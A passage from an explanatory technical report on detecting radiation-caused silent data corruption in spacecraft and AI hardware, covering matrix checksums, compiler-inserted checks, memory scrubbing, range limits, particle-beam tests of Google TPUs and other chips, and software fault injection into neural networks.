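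The amount of extra work depends on the size of the matrices. For two-by-two matrices, the method takes 18 multiplications instead of 8, which is more than the 16 needed to do the calculation twice. For matrices with n rows and columns, the extra work is roughly 2/n of the original, so at 1,000 rows it is only about 0.2 per cent, plus the time to compute and compare the sums.

Huang and Abraham designed the method for machines with many processors, where a faulty processor corrupts only a few numbers. On a single processor, one fault could corrupt all of them. They calculate that the checks would still catch at least 99.9 per cent of random errors in a matrix with nine rows. But permanent faults are not random, and the checks can miss them. For example, a multiplier that doubled every product would also double the checksums, so they would still match.

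The method also works for adding matrices and for some ways of solving equations, but it requires operations that preserve sums. It cannot check the main step in the rover's program, because comparing each pixel with its neighbours does not preserve sums.

### Why rounding needs a threshold

With whole numbers, the sums match exactly unless something has gone wrong. But most scientific and AI programs use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, as in +1.5 × 2³. The fraction has a limited number of digits, so the computer has to round.

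AI programs often use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which has seven fraction bits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 200 + 101 comes out as 300 or 302. A row sum and its checksum can therefore differ slightly even when the hardware works correctly. The program has to accept differences up to some threshold, so it misses any errors smaller than that.

An older rule derives the threshold from the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the format's rounding error, and is valid only if that product is at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, calculated that for sums of 4,096 terms the product is about 0.0005 in a 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16. When they used the rule with bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

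Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the normal rounding differences instead. He ran 20,000 matrix multiplications without faults and extrapolated a threshold that should give one false alarm in a million multiplications. Then he flipped single bits in the results, 200 times for each group of bits:

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 of 200 |
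| Lower half of the exponent | 138 of 200 |
| Upper part of the fraction | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three bits of the fraction | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76 per cent of the exponent flips, well short of the 90 per cent target Khosla set before collecting any data. It still caught none of the errors when four low fraction bits were flipped at once. These flips change a number by about 3 per cent at most, too little to stand out from the rounding in a sum of thousands of numbers.

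Khosla also found that some exponent flips made the difference between the sums non-finite, and a simple "greater than" test failed to flag it. The largest errors were therefore counted as misses until he corrected the code.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates a separate threshold for each row from the average, smallest and largest values in the data. The method gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each set-up. In bfloat16, it caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits, but at most 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit, which double or halve a number.

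Gao and colleagues caught fewer medium-sized errors as the sums got longer, but Khosla's detection rate for sign flips stayed between 73 and 81 per cent for sums of 512 to 8,192 terms. The results probably differ because Khosla remeasured the rounding differences for each length, whereas Gao and colleagues used thresholds that become looser for larger matrices.

Many AI chips add up bfloat16 products in a 32-bit format and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the sums before this rounding can reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking afterward can, but it requires changing the multiplication routine.

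They also use a second, weighted checksum to find the error without column sums. In the example above, the weighted sum of row 1 should be 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but the flipped bit makes it 127. The weighted sum is therefore off by 64, while the plain sum is off by 32. Dividing 64 by 32 gives 2, so the error is in column 2.

### Checksums in neural networks

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs, called activations, by a matrix of weights learned in training. Most of the network's computation is matrix multiplication, so checksums can cover a large part of it. Many networks on small devices use 8-bit whole numbers, so the sums are exact and the check needs no threshold for rounding error.

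The overhead is modest, averaging 12 per cent in tests by Gao and colleagues on a Huawei AI chip. They put the overhead of duplication at over 200 per cent, which seems high, since a plain second run adds about 100 per cent.

Keeping fewer sums can save more work. *ReaLM* (2025) describes checks that compare only the total of the whole result. In the example, that total would be 166 instead of 134, which reveals the error but not its location. *ReaLM*'s own method also ignores errors too small or too rare to affect a language model's output, so the computer doesn't waste time repeating calculations.

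Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, go further and replace checksums with a mathematical limit on how large each result can be. The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squares, and no result can be larger than the length of the row times the length of the column that produce it. For the 22 in the example, the row (1, 2) has length 2.24 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the limit is 22.4. The check catches the corrupted value of 54 because it is above this limit. If a flip had turned 22 into 6, the check would have missed it because 6 is below the limit.

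To save memory, Altenbernd and colleagues use one limit for the whole matrix: the length of the longest row times that of the longest column, which is 50 here. With that limit, a bit flip that turned the 19 into 27 would also pass.

In tests with injected faults on four ordinary language models, this loose limit kept 99 per cent of the detection ability of checksums and cut the checking overhead by 87 per cent. The checksums had added 6 to 13 per cent to the running time. Both methods missed some faults that changed the model's output, so the 99 per cent is relative to checksums and is not the share of all errors caught. Both mainly catch large errors, which probably explains why they perform alike.

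The limit did much worse in a "mixture of experts" model, where a small calculation called a router selects which parts of the network process each piece of text. A slight error can change the router's selection, so the limit had only 55 per cent of the checksums' detection ability. Neither method covered the matrix products in the models' attention step, because the software merges several operations there into one.

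All these results come from tests in which researchers flipped bits in the numbers the checks examine. Ma and colleagues instead tested checksums on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of real silent errors. The checks regularly raised an alarm on only one machine. Ma's team suggests that most errors may have been too small to detect, that the extra checksum calculations may have made errors rarer by changing the load on the chips, or that the errors happened outside the matrix multiplications.

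This is the most realistic test of the method, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. The checks ran in a 32-bit format, while Ma and colleagues had earlier counted the machines' errors in bfloat16, and three of the 15 machines had shown none in that count. The result is still discouraging, and a low alarm count from checksums should not be taken as proof that a machine is healthy. Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating some of the calculations may be the best way to detect these errors reliably.

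### Duplicated instructions

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, can also add checks to the program. Esposito, Albanese and colleagues (2015), in *COTS-Based High-Performance Computing for Space Applications*, describe a method that keeps two copies of every variable, performs each operation on both and compares them whenever the program reads the variable. Suppose a counter goes from 7 to 8 in both copies, and a bit flip then changes one copy from 8 to 0 (1000 to 0000 in binary). The next time the program reads the counter, it finds that the copies differ and reports an error.

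Comparing duplicate values as the program runs detects an error almost at once, rather than at the end of a second run. The copies sit in different memory cells, so one weak bit can damage only one of them. Some versions save memory by duplicating only the values inside the processor, but they rely on error-correcting memory, which the rover's Snapdragon lacks.

Complete duplication saves little, if any, work compared with a second run, because the processor executes about twice as many instructions, plus the comparisons. Esposito and colleagues note that duplicating whole procedures or programs has a lower overhead but takes longer to reveal an error. The method also misses an input that was already wrong when the program copied it, a permanently faulty circuit that handles both copies the same way, and errors in any software not built with the special compiler.

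Wang and colleagues propose repeating only the instructions that determine which way the program goes at each branch, such as those that decide whether a loop continues. The operator could choose how much to repeat according to the power available. The researchers had not yet measured how much this would save or how many errors it would miss.

### Control-flow signatures

A flipped bit can also make a program jump to the wrong place. To detect this, a compiler divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish, and gives each block a number called a signature. The program updates a running value every time it enters a block and checks that the value matches the block's signature.

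Suppose block A has the signature 0101 and block B, which should follow it, has 0110. The signatures differ in their last two bits, so on entering B the program flips the last two bits of the running value. If the program came from A, the result is 0110, which matches B's signature. If a fault made it jump to B from a block with the signature 1001, the result would be 1010, and the program would report an error because the values don't match.

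Esposito and colleagues describe one version of the signature check that triggers a division by zero when the signature is wrong, so that the processor's ordinary error handling takes over. Another version is faster but adds branch instructions, which a fault can also affect. Compiler-inserted checks for both data and control flow have flown on the ARGOS satellite.

The method cannot detect that the program has taken the wrong branch if that branch is one the program allows. If a bit flip changes a temperature from 20 to 84 degrees and the program shuts down a heater as a result, every signature is still correct. The method would also have missed the rover's one-millimetre difference, which probably came from the program running the right steps on wrong data.

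A separate chip can do some of the checking. Esposito and colleagues built a computer for the European Space Agency from commercial parts. It has a timer, called a watchdog, that checks whether a particular signature arrives within a set time after each stage. Another watchdog times the whole cycle and raises an alarm if the program takes too long or finishes impossibly early. The computer still runs each stage twice, because a program can produce wrong data even when it runs on time and in the right order.

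### Scrubbing memory

The benefit of scrubbing depends on how often it is done. Suppose a memory the size of the Snapdragon's had error correction and 10 bit flips a day. Over a year without scrubbing, the chance of two flips landing in the same 64-bit word, which the error correction could not repair, would be about 3 per cent. Daily scrubbing would reduce that chance to about 0.01 per cent.

When memory has no error correction, software has to calculate and store the check bits, which is slow. Wang and colleagues found that checking 2 GB this way takes a Snapdragon 801 more than seven minutes. That is about five times as long as the rover's 81-second position calculation, so the program could easily use a damaged value before the scrubber reached it. They propose running the checks on the chip's signal processor, which is often idle on spacecraft, and starting with the memory that the program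 is likely to read next.

Software scrubbing also has trouble with data that change. If a program writes a new value without updating the check bits, the scrubber will flag the new value as an error. Scrubbing therefore works best for data that stay the same, such as program code, pictures and maps.

A simpler check might be enough for the rover. The picture files in storage already have checksums, and the program could recompute these from the copies in working memory at the end of each run. Ten pictures at 1280 by 960 pixels, the size the team used in its accuracy tests, take up only about 12 megabytes at one byte per pixel. If a weak bit lost its charge during the run, it would usually still be wrong at the end, so the checksum would reveal it. The check would not cover intermediate results, such as the overhead mosaic.

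Scrubbing can't repair a weak bit, but if the scrubber logs its corrections, the bit's address will keep appearing in the log, which is evidence of permanent damage.

### Plausibility checks

Some answers are much easier to check than to calculate. Solving 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns by the standard method takes roughly 330 million multiplications. Substituting the solution back into the equations to see whether they balance takes one million, or 0.3 per cent as many. The check will still pass if the equations were wrong in memory.

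Other checks only test whether an answer is reasonable, like the rover's limit on how far a new position may be from the old one. Wang and colleagues propose a general version that checks the order of magnitude of each multiplication or division. For example, 3,000 × 0.02 = 60. In binary, 3,000 is 1.46 × 2¹¹ and 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. Adding the exponents gives 5, so the answer must lie between 2⁵ (32) and 2⁷ (128). The check would catch a bit flip that turned 60 into 240, but would miss one that turned it into 120.

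Wang and colleagues say that on one common ARM processor, finding an order of magnitude takes one clock cycle, while a floating-point operation can take seven. This is promising, but they give no figures for a complete program. The check is also designed to ignore flips in the fraction, which change a number by at most 50 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the program, since a 50 per cent error might not matter in the brightness of one pixel but would in the rover's distance from a cliff.

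Plausibility checks can take very little computation, but someone has to design them for each program and choose the limits. If the limits are too tight, the computer will reject unusual but correct results, which may be the ones scientists most want to see.

### Range limits and selective protection

Neural networks allow a similar check inside the calculation. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an earlier method called Ranger, which records the normal range of activations in each layer and then forces any value outside that range back to the limit.

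Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 6. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could overwhelm every later layer. Ranger would replace it with 6. That value is still wrong, but the network has a fair chance of giving the right answer. The same flip turns 3 into almost zero, which is within the range, so Ranger would not change it.

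Ranger adds little to networks that use 8-bit whole numbers, because these already limit each layer's values to a fixed range. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested six such image-recognition networks and found that Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91 per cent of the activation layers, so Ranger could detect almost nothing there.

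Protecting only the parts of a network where errors do the most harm can also be enough. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced the worst failures in a small language model to weights that multiply one unusually large activation. Its magnitude was about 6, while the activations around it were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. A bit flip that changes a weight by 0.5 would shift the result by about 3 if the weight multiplies the large activation, but by no more than 0.1 for most of the others.

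*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) recommends checksums only for layers that produce no more numbers than they receive. Errors tend to grow in layers that reduce the amount of data and to fade in layers that expand it.

They also suggest repeating only the first step of a language model's answer. These models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the first token strongly influences the rest. Generating that token twice and comparing the results would add about one step to a 500-step answer. But both attempts use the same stored record of the user's question. If an error damaged this record, the two tokens could match and both be wrong, just as one weak bit could spoil both of the rover's runs.

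Selective protection depends on how well tests identify the sensitive parts. Those parts differ between models, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after changing the network or its number format.

### How the checks compare

| Check | Stored data | Data in use | Control flow | Final answer | Extra computing | Programmer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run | If damage affects the runs differently | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 100% | Low |
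| Matrix checksums | Inputs, after summing | Matrix products | No | No | 6–13% in language models | Moderate |
| Duplicated instructions | If memory holds two copies | Yes | Partly | Until the last comparison | About 100% if complete | Low with a suitable compiler |
| Control-flow signatures | No | No | Forbidden jumps | No | Depends on number of blocks | Low with a suitable compiler |
| Scrubbing | Yes | No | No | No | Little in hardware, a lot in software | Low in hardware, high in software |
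| Plausibility checks | No | Large errors | Only if the answer looks wrong | Large errors | Usually very small | High |
| Range limits | No | Very large activations | No | No | One comparison per activation | Low after measuring the ranges |
| Selective protection | Chosen parts | Chosen parts | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Depends on the share protected | High |

A satellite that runs a neural network all day could sensibly use error-correcting memory with scrubbing, checksums on the matrix products, and a full second run on a small sample of the pictures. The sample would give some idea of how many errors the other checks miss. Perseverance would gain less from this combination, because it has time for a second run and no single check in the table covers as much.

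## Beam tests of processors and AI chips

How much checking a spacecraft needs depends on how often radiation makes its computer return a wrong answer. Estimates of this rate can be very uncertain. Published figures for the rover's Snapdragon range from 1.6 to 4,313 bit flips a day. Engineers can measure a chip's sensitivity to radiation directly by running it in a particle accelerator's beam, where it receives years' worth of particles in minutes.

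### How a beam test works

An accelerator usually delivers one kind of particle at a time, so engineers pick the one closest to the radiation the chip will face. For computers on the ground or in aircraft, they use neutrons. The ChipIR beamline in Britain reproduces the energies of neutrons in the atmosphere, according to *Trikarenos* (2024), which reports tests of a fault-tolerant processor. For satellites in low orbit, engineers mostly use protons.

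Heavy-ion beams simulate the heavier cosmic rays. The ions leave much more charge in a chip than protons do, but many cannot get through its packaging. *Irradiation Tests for Commercial Off-the Shelf Components with Atmospheric-like Neutrons and Heavy-Ions* (2023) reports opening chips for this reason before exposing them to krypton ions with LETs of 34 and 45.

During the exposure, the chip repeats a calculation whose correct result the engineers know. Another computer compares each output with that result. This computer should sit outside the beam, because a bit flip in the comparison could hide an error or create a false one. The engineers count wrong outputs as silent errors and count crashes and hangs separately. If the output is correct, either no fault occurred or the program masked it.

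The count also depends on what the engineers compare. A neural network that labels pictures gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Comparing all the scores reveals every change in the output, including changes that engineers would miss if they compared only the chosen label, because the network still picks the same one.

The cross-section is the number of errors divided by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. If a chip returns 50 wrong answers while 10 billion protons cross each square centimetre, its cross-section for silent errors is 50 / 10¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². The unit is an area because the chip behaves like a target of that size that produces an error whenever a particle hits it.

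Engineers calculate the error rate in orbit by multiplying the cross-section by the number of particles that cross each square centimetre in a given time. If 3.2 million protons cross each square centimetre in a day, this chip will make 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 3.2 million = 0.016 silent errors a day, or about one every two months.

A small error count makes the result uncertain. With 50 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number of errors runs from 37 to 66. If a test produces no errors, engineers can only set an upper limit, which they calculate by dividing 3 by the number of particles per square centimetre. They use 3 because a test that produces three errors on average has a 5 per cent chance of producing none.

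### What accelerated testing assumes

Converting beam results this way assumes that the number of particles matters but not how quickly they arrive. This assumption is fine if each error comes from a single particle and the program restarts afterwards, but it can mislead if the chip's protection needs time to work. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, used a neutron beam in which one minute equalled 1,844 years at ground level. If error-correcting memory in such a beam were scrubbed once a minute, 1,844 years' worth of flips would build up between scrubs, and some words would contain two flips, which would almost never happen in normal use.

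The conversion also assumes that the chip does not change during the test, but the beam slowly damages it. In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced each circuit board with an unused copy after it had received a set number of protons. They recorded 133 failures of the Linux operating system on three kinds of commercial board suitable for small satellites.

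A cross-section depends on the program as well as the chip. Memon's team kept the processor, memory and storage busy so that more of the bits held data the system needed. This produces more failures in the limited beam time, but the results probably overstate how often an idle satellite computer would fail.

### Vision transformers on Google's Coral chip

The Coral is a small Google chip that runs neural networks on at most two watts, which makes it attractive for small satellites as well as for cars and drones. It does its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of simple circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours. The buffers that feed the array have no error protection.

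Coelho and colleagues tested six vision transformers on the Coral. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses parts called attention heads to work out how the patches relate to each other. The beam covered the Coral but not the Raspberry Pi computer that checked its answers, so the researchers could attribute the errors to the Coral.

Silent errors were much more common than crashes, partly because the software most likely to crash ran on the Raspberry Pi. The rates of silent errors differed widely between models:

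| Model | Attention heads | Silent errors relative to ViT-8 |
|---|---|---|
| CCT | 8 | 0.58 |
| ViT-8 | 8 | 1 |
| ViT-16 | 16 | 5.31 |
| EfficientFormer, three sizes | 8 | Similar to ViT-16 |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that errors become more likely as models get larger. The comparison between ViT-8 and ViT-16 supports this, but the three EfficientFormers do not. The middle one is 2.54 times as large as the smallest, yet their error rates were very similar.

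Coelho and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of heads. Doubling the size of a single head made little difference in the beam, while a block with 16 large heads had 2.51 times the error rate of a block with eight small ones. This is reasonable evidence, although a block with 16 small heads would have been a cleaner test. The number of heads cannot explain why the EfficientFormers, with eight heads each, did as badly as ViT-16. The researchers attribute this to other design differences, which they had not yet tested separately.

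Most silent errors changed the scores without changing the label. On average, these errors shifted the correct label's score by about 4 per cent in ViT-8 and by 1.4 per cent in CCT. When the label did change, the correct label still had one of the five highest scores.

The team could not read the Coral's intermediate results, so they ran separate pieces of the models in the beam and recorded the wrong outputs. They later fed these outputs into the complete models to see whether the label changed. Errors were most frequent in the transformer layers, which do most of the computing, but these errors rarely changed the label. Errors in the first step, which turns patches into numbers, changed the label in about 15 per cent of cases in ViT-8 and 20 per cent in ViT-16.

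Running that first step twice would add very little computation and would protect the most sensitive part of the model. CCT already has some protection because its patches overlap, so a damaged patch shares information with its neighbours. The researchers suggest that this explains its low error rate.

On the ground, radiation errors are not a good reason to choose a smaller model. Without radiation, ViT-8 mislabels 7 per cent of pictures, compared with only 3 per cent for ViT-16. One second in the beam equalled about 31 years of natural exposure, so even one error per second in the beam would mean about one every 31 years on the ground. The rate would be higher in space, but a neutron test cannot show by how much.

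The paper also overstates its total exposure. It gives 258 billion years for 266 hours in the beam, but at 1,844 years a minute the total is about 29 million years. That equals 258 billion hours, so the authors probably wrote "years" when they meant "hours".

### Faults that spoil a block of numbers

Some of the same researchers later compared different particles. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed Google's tensor processing units, the chip family that includes the Coral, to neutrons, protons and heavy ions. The exposure was equivalent to 104 million years on Earth and more than 1,000 years in space.

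In the beam tests, faults corrupted rectangular blocks of neighbouring numbers in a layer's output, which is a tensor (a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions). A common way to simulate radiation, by contrast, is to flip one bit in one number.

A single fault can corrupt several numbers in a matrix multiplication. Multiplying [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by [[5, 6], [7, 8]] should give [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. If one bit flips in the second matrix and turns the 5 (0101) into 13 (1101), the result is [[27, 22], [67, 50]]. The whole first column is wrong because both of its numbers depend on the 5. In a systolic array, a number passes through many circuits in turn, so a damaged number can spoil a row, a column or a larger block of the result.

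Huang and Abraham's checksums would detect this fault if it happened after the computer calculated them, but could not correct it because they can locate only a single wrong number.

The team also built TPU-FI, a program that injects the fault patterns seen in the beam into the routines that do a neural network's arithmetic. In *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*, Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) explains the reason for combining beam tests with software fault injection. Beam tests are accurate but slow and expensive, while software injection is fast but often inaccurate because it ignores how the hardware works.

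TPU-FI's predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. If it predicts ten failures a year, an error of that size would put the real figure at about 6 or 17. This is very good compared with the rover's estimates, which differ by a factor of almost 2,700. But the team tuned TPU-FI with beam data, so it may do worse on a chip of a different design that nobody has tested in a beam.

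The researchers then injected six million faults, far more than they could have collected in a beam. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues found that convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, and fully connected layers, which combine all their inputs, were more vulnerable than other layers. This finding and the Coral result, in which the model that used convolutions did best, can both be true because the Coral test compared whole models. A model can benefit from convolutions in its first step even if those layers are among its more vulnerable parts.

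The path a fault took also depended on the input, especially in models with attention heads. Testing a network with only a few pictures could therefore give a misleading error rate.

### Google's proton test of Trillium

Google is studying whether satellites could carry the much larger chips it uses in its data centres. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report a proton test of one such chip, Trillium. They call it the first published radiation test of a high-performance chip of this kind. Google launched a satellite in October 2026, 11 months after they published the test.

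The planned mission was in a low orbit, with shielding equivalent to ten millimetres of aluminium. A chip there would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The 67 MeV proton beam was wide enough to cover the whole chip package, including the high-bandwidth memory (stacks of dynamic memory beside the processor). The protons passed through a heatsink and a circuit board first, so they reached the chip with lower and more varied energies.

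The high-bandwidth memory was the part most sensitive to total dose. Its stress tests began to show irregularities at about 2,000 rads, nearly three times the dose expected over the mission. All other tests, including one that ran a complete AI model, still worked at 15,000 rads, 20 times the mission dose. The team found no permanent failures due to dose, but only one chip received the full 15,000 rads, and others may tolerate less.

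**Errors.** A chip that survives the dose can still return wrong answers. The team measured how much dose the hardware absorbed, on average, for each error or crash. Dividing by 150 rads a year gives the expected time between events in orbit:

| Event | Dose per event | Time between events in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in an AI model | 14.4–20 rads | 35–49 days |
| Detected but uncorrectable memory error | 44 rads | 107 days |
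| Crash linked to the host server's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash linked to the host server's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| System crash linked to the Trillium chip | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

One rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre in this beam, so the cross-section for silent errors is between 6 and 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. At 17 rads per error, a typical figure in the test, a chip would have about nine silent errors a year, or 0.024 a day.

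The silent errors came mainly from the processor's logic and its on-chip static memory. In some tests the data were wrong even though the high-bandwidth memory had reported no uncorrectable error. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar weakness in Nvidia's graphics processors, where error-correcting memory can cut errors tenfold but does not correct those that start in unprotected circuits. A satellite that carries Trillium chips would therefore need to check its calculations as well as its memory.

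Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate roughly one failure in three million answers if a chip gives one answer a second, and say this is probably acceptable. That judgment seems right for a single chip answering questions, but 1,000 chips would make about 24 silent errors a day. If the chips were training a model together, an error in one could affect the others' work. The researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

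The conversion to orbit is rough because it assumes that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam. Electrons add to the dose but cause few upsets, which would make the estimate too high. Heavy cosmic rays add little to the dose but are very likely to cause upsets, which would make it too low.

### A commercial processor running Linux

A more recent test shows how a silent error can persist. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial chip that combines an ordinary processor with programmable logic. The circuits in that logic depend on settings stored in memory. The researchers want to develop software protection so that chips like this can run neural networks in space.

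The processor ran Linux, and the programmable part ran a small network that labelled pictures. The network processed pictures in blocks of 100, drawn at random from a set of ten. The set included trucks, dogs, horses, ships, a frog and an aeroplane, but no birds.

In one block, the network labelled the first 61 pictures correctly and the next 39 as birds. Only the comparison with the known answers revealed the problem. The program kept returning an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, Linux reported no related error and the power readings were normal. The memory had passed a test before the block began, but the test covered only 0.5 per cent of it.

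Repeating the calculation straight away would not have helped either. If a satellite had labelled the same picture twice during those 39 answers, both runs would probably have returned "bird" and the comparison would have passed. The rover team restarted the base station between runs to try to prevent this kind of common-cause fault. Reloading the programmable logic might have cleared the fault. The system did reload it at the end of the block, but the next block failed to finish, so the test could not show whether this worked.

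Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong labels as one event because they appear to have had a single cause. In total, the team recorded two silent events and seven interruptions, four of which needed a reboot or a reset of the board. On Trillium and the Coral, silent errors had been much more common than crashes. Much of the difference probably arose because the protons here also hit the processor that ran Linux and, in some runs, the main memory.

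The two silent events give a cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Even the upper end may be too low for a satellite that runs the network all day, because the network ran for only about 2.3 seconds out of every 40 but the calculation counts the protons that arrived throughout. Continuous use could produce up to 17 times as many silent errors.

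The researchers also saved only the winning label, so they could not count errors that changed the scores but not the label. They had label records for only 62 of the 92 blocks, and the gaps were largest at the proton energies where the silent events occurred.

An accelerated test can exaggerate a problem. During one interruption, the system failed again after a reboot and could not restart while the beam was on. Linux takes about a minute to start, and in that time the board received more than seven months' worth of protons, based on Google's estimate of the dose in orbit. A restart in orbit would very rarely coincide with another fault.

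### What beams cannot show

Quinn, Graham and colleagues note that no single beam reproduces the mixture of particles in space, where each orbit has its own spectrum of ions. Testing with several beams, as Coelho, Sadati and colleagues did, covers more of this range. Google has published only proton results for Trillium, although cosmic rays would also strike the chip in its planned orbit.

Protons rarely produce fragments that deposit as much energy as the heaviest cosmic rays, so a chip can pass a proton test and still be vulnerable to a single heavy ion. This matters most for latch-up and other destructive failures. Ingenuity's engineers tested some parts up to an LET of 37 for this reason. Memon and colleagues left latch-up out of their 2025 tests.

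Beam tests also deliver radiation much faster than space does. At the highest intensity available in Google's test, a chip would receive its five-year dose in 45 seconds. Real ageing includes years of heating and cooling, and Söderström and colleagues found that radiation damage changes with time. A test lasting a few hours could miss cells that fail only occasionally, as many of the rover's weak bits did.

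It is also hard to tell where inside a chip a fault began. In the 2026 test, Memon and colleagues used a narrow beam that mainly covered the chip and a wide one that also covered the main memory. All nine events happened under the wide beam. Two of the energies were used with both beams. If beam width made no difference, there would be a 1.6 per cent chance of all the interruptions at those energies happening under the wide beam. This suggests that the interruptions began in the memory or another part of the board. But the wide-beam runs all came last, after the board had absorbed at least 8,000 rads, so accumulated damage could also explain the result.

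The cause of the 39 "bird" answers is just as hard to trace. The researchers ruled out a frozen output, which would have repeated the last correct answer, "dog". They also ruled out an output of all zeros, which would have given "aeroplane". The fault could still have been in the programmable logic, the stored model or the path between them.

Circuit simulations can help narrow this down. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, combined neutron and proton tests of tensor processing units with hardware simulations and injected faults to trace errors from the silicon to the model's answer. In a simulation, researchers can choose which bit to flip and follow every step, but they still need beam tests to decide which faults are realistic.

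## Deliberately injected faults in programs and neural networks

In fault injection, researchers flip a chosen bit in a simulated chip or a running program and see how this affects the result. But they only learn about the faults their tool can produce.

### Where to flip the bit

The most detailed method simulates the chip's circuits. Researchers stop the simulation at a chosen clock cycle, invert one stored bit and let the program continue. The fault can be in a cache or a control circuit as well as in a number. These simulations are slow, and Wang and colleagues say that one such simulator takes about 15 minutes just to start Linux. Manufacturers also keep the designs of their latest graphics processors secret. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits simulators to old designs.

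A faster method runs the program on a real chip and flips bits in its registers. A tool records the instructions the program executes, picks one at random and changes a register it uses. Registers hold memory addresses as well as numbers, so these changes can cause crashes as well as wrong results. The method leaves out circuits that no instruction refers to, such as those that schedule the work. It is still slow for language models. Summarising one passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues used single questions or passages instead of complete test sets.

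Researchers can also use a debugger to pause a program and flip a bit anywhere in its memory. This works for almost any program, but it doesn't reproduce errors in caches or in the processor's arithmetic.

The simplest way to inject a fault is to change the program's variables. In a neural network, a few lines of code can alter a weight before a layer uses it or an activation after a layer produces it. Huang and colleagues built a tool that does this and adds only 10 to 15 per cent to the running time. However, a corrupted weight cannot send the program to a wrong memory address, so this method does not reproduce most crashes.

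None of these methods shows how often faults occur. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, calculate a failure rate for each part of a chip and add up the results:

failure rate = flips per bit × number of bits × chance that a flip changes the answer

The estimated flip rate on the ground is about 20 per megabit per billion hours. At that rate, a buffer of 784 kilobytes, or about 6 megabits, would have roughly 125 flips in a billion hours. If one flip in 100 changed the answer, the buffer would cause about 1.25 wrong answers in that time. Fault injection measures only the fraction of flips that change the answer. The flip rate has to come from beam tests or field records, and any error in it changes the result proportionally.

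### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits hold 126, from which the hardware subtracts 127 to give 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and turns the weight into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes the original 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

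The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights. Flipping it to 1 makes the number enormous. In numbers outside that range the bit is 1, and flipping it to 0 shrinks them to almost zero. Li and colleagues found that flips from 0 to 1 did more harm, because most values in a network are close to zero anyway.

The damage also depends on the number format:

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | 0.5 after its top exponent bit flips |
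|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 32 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 16 | 5 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 8 | None | No exponent; any flip changes the number by at most 128 steps |

If one step of an 8-bit weight is worth 0.005, a single bit flip can change the weight by at most 0.64. This is about the largest weight the format can hold at this scale, so the damaged weight will not be far larger than all the others. The scale is usually a floating-point number that many weights share, and a flip there could do much more damage.

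Even changing a weight by 128 steps or fewer can sometimes ruin a model. *Rotated Robustness* reports tests that flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model with 8-bit weights. The model collapsed in some trials, and replaying the flips one at a time showed that a single bit could be enough. The paper traced such failures to weights that multiply an unusually large activation. Radiation would take a very long time to flip as many bits as the tests did, but one flip in such a weight could cause the same failure. The trials don't show how rare the dangerous bits are.

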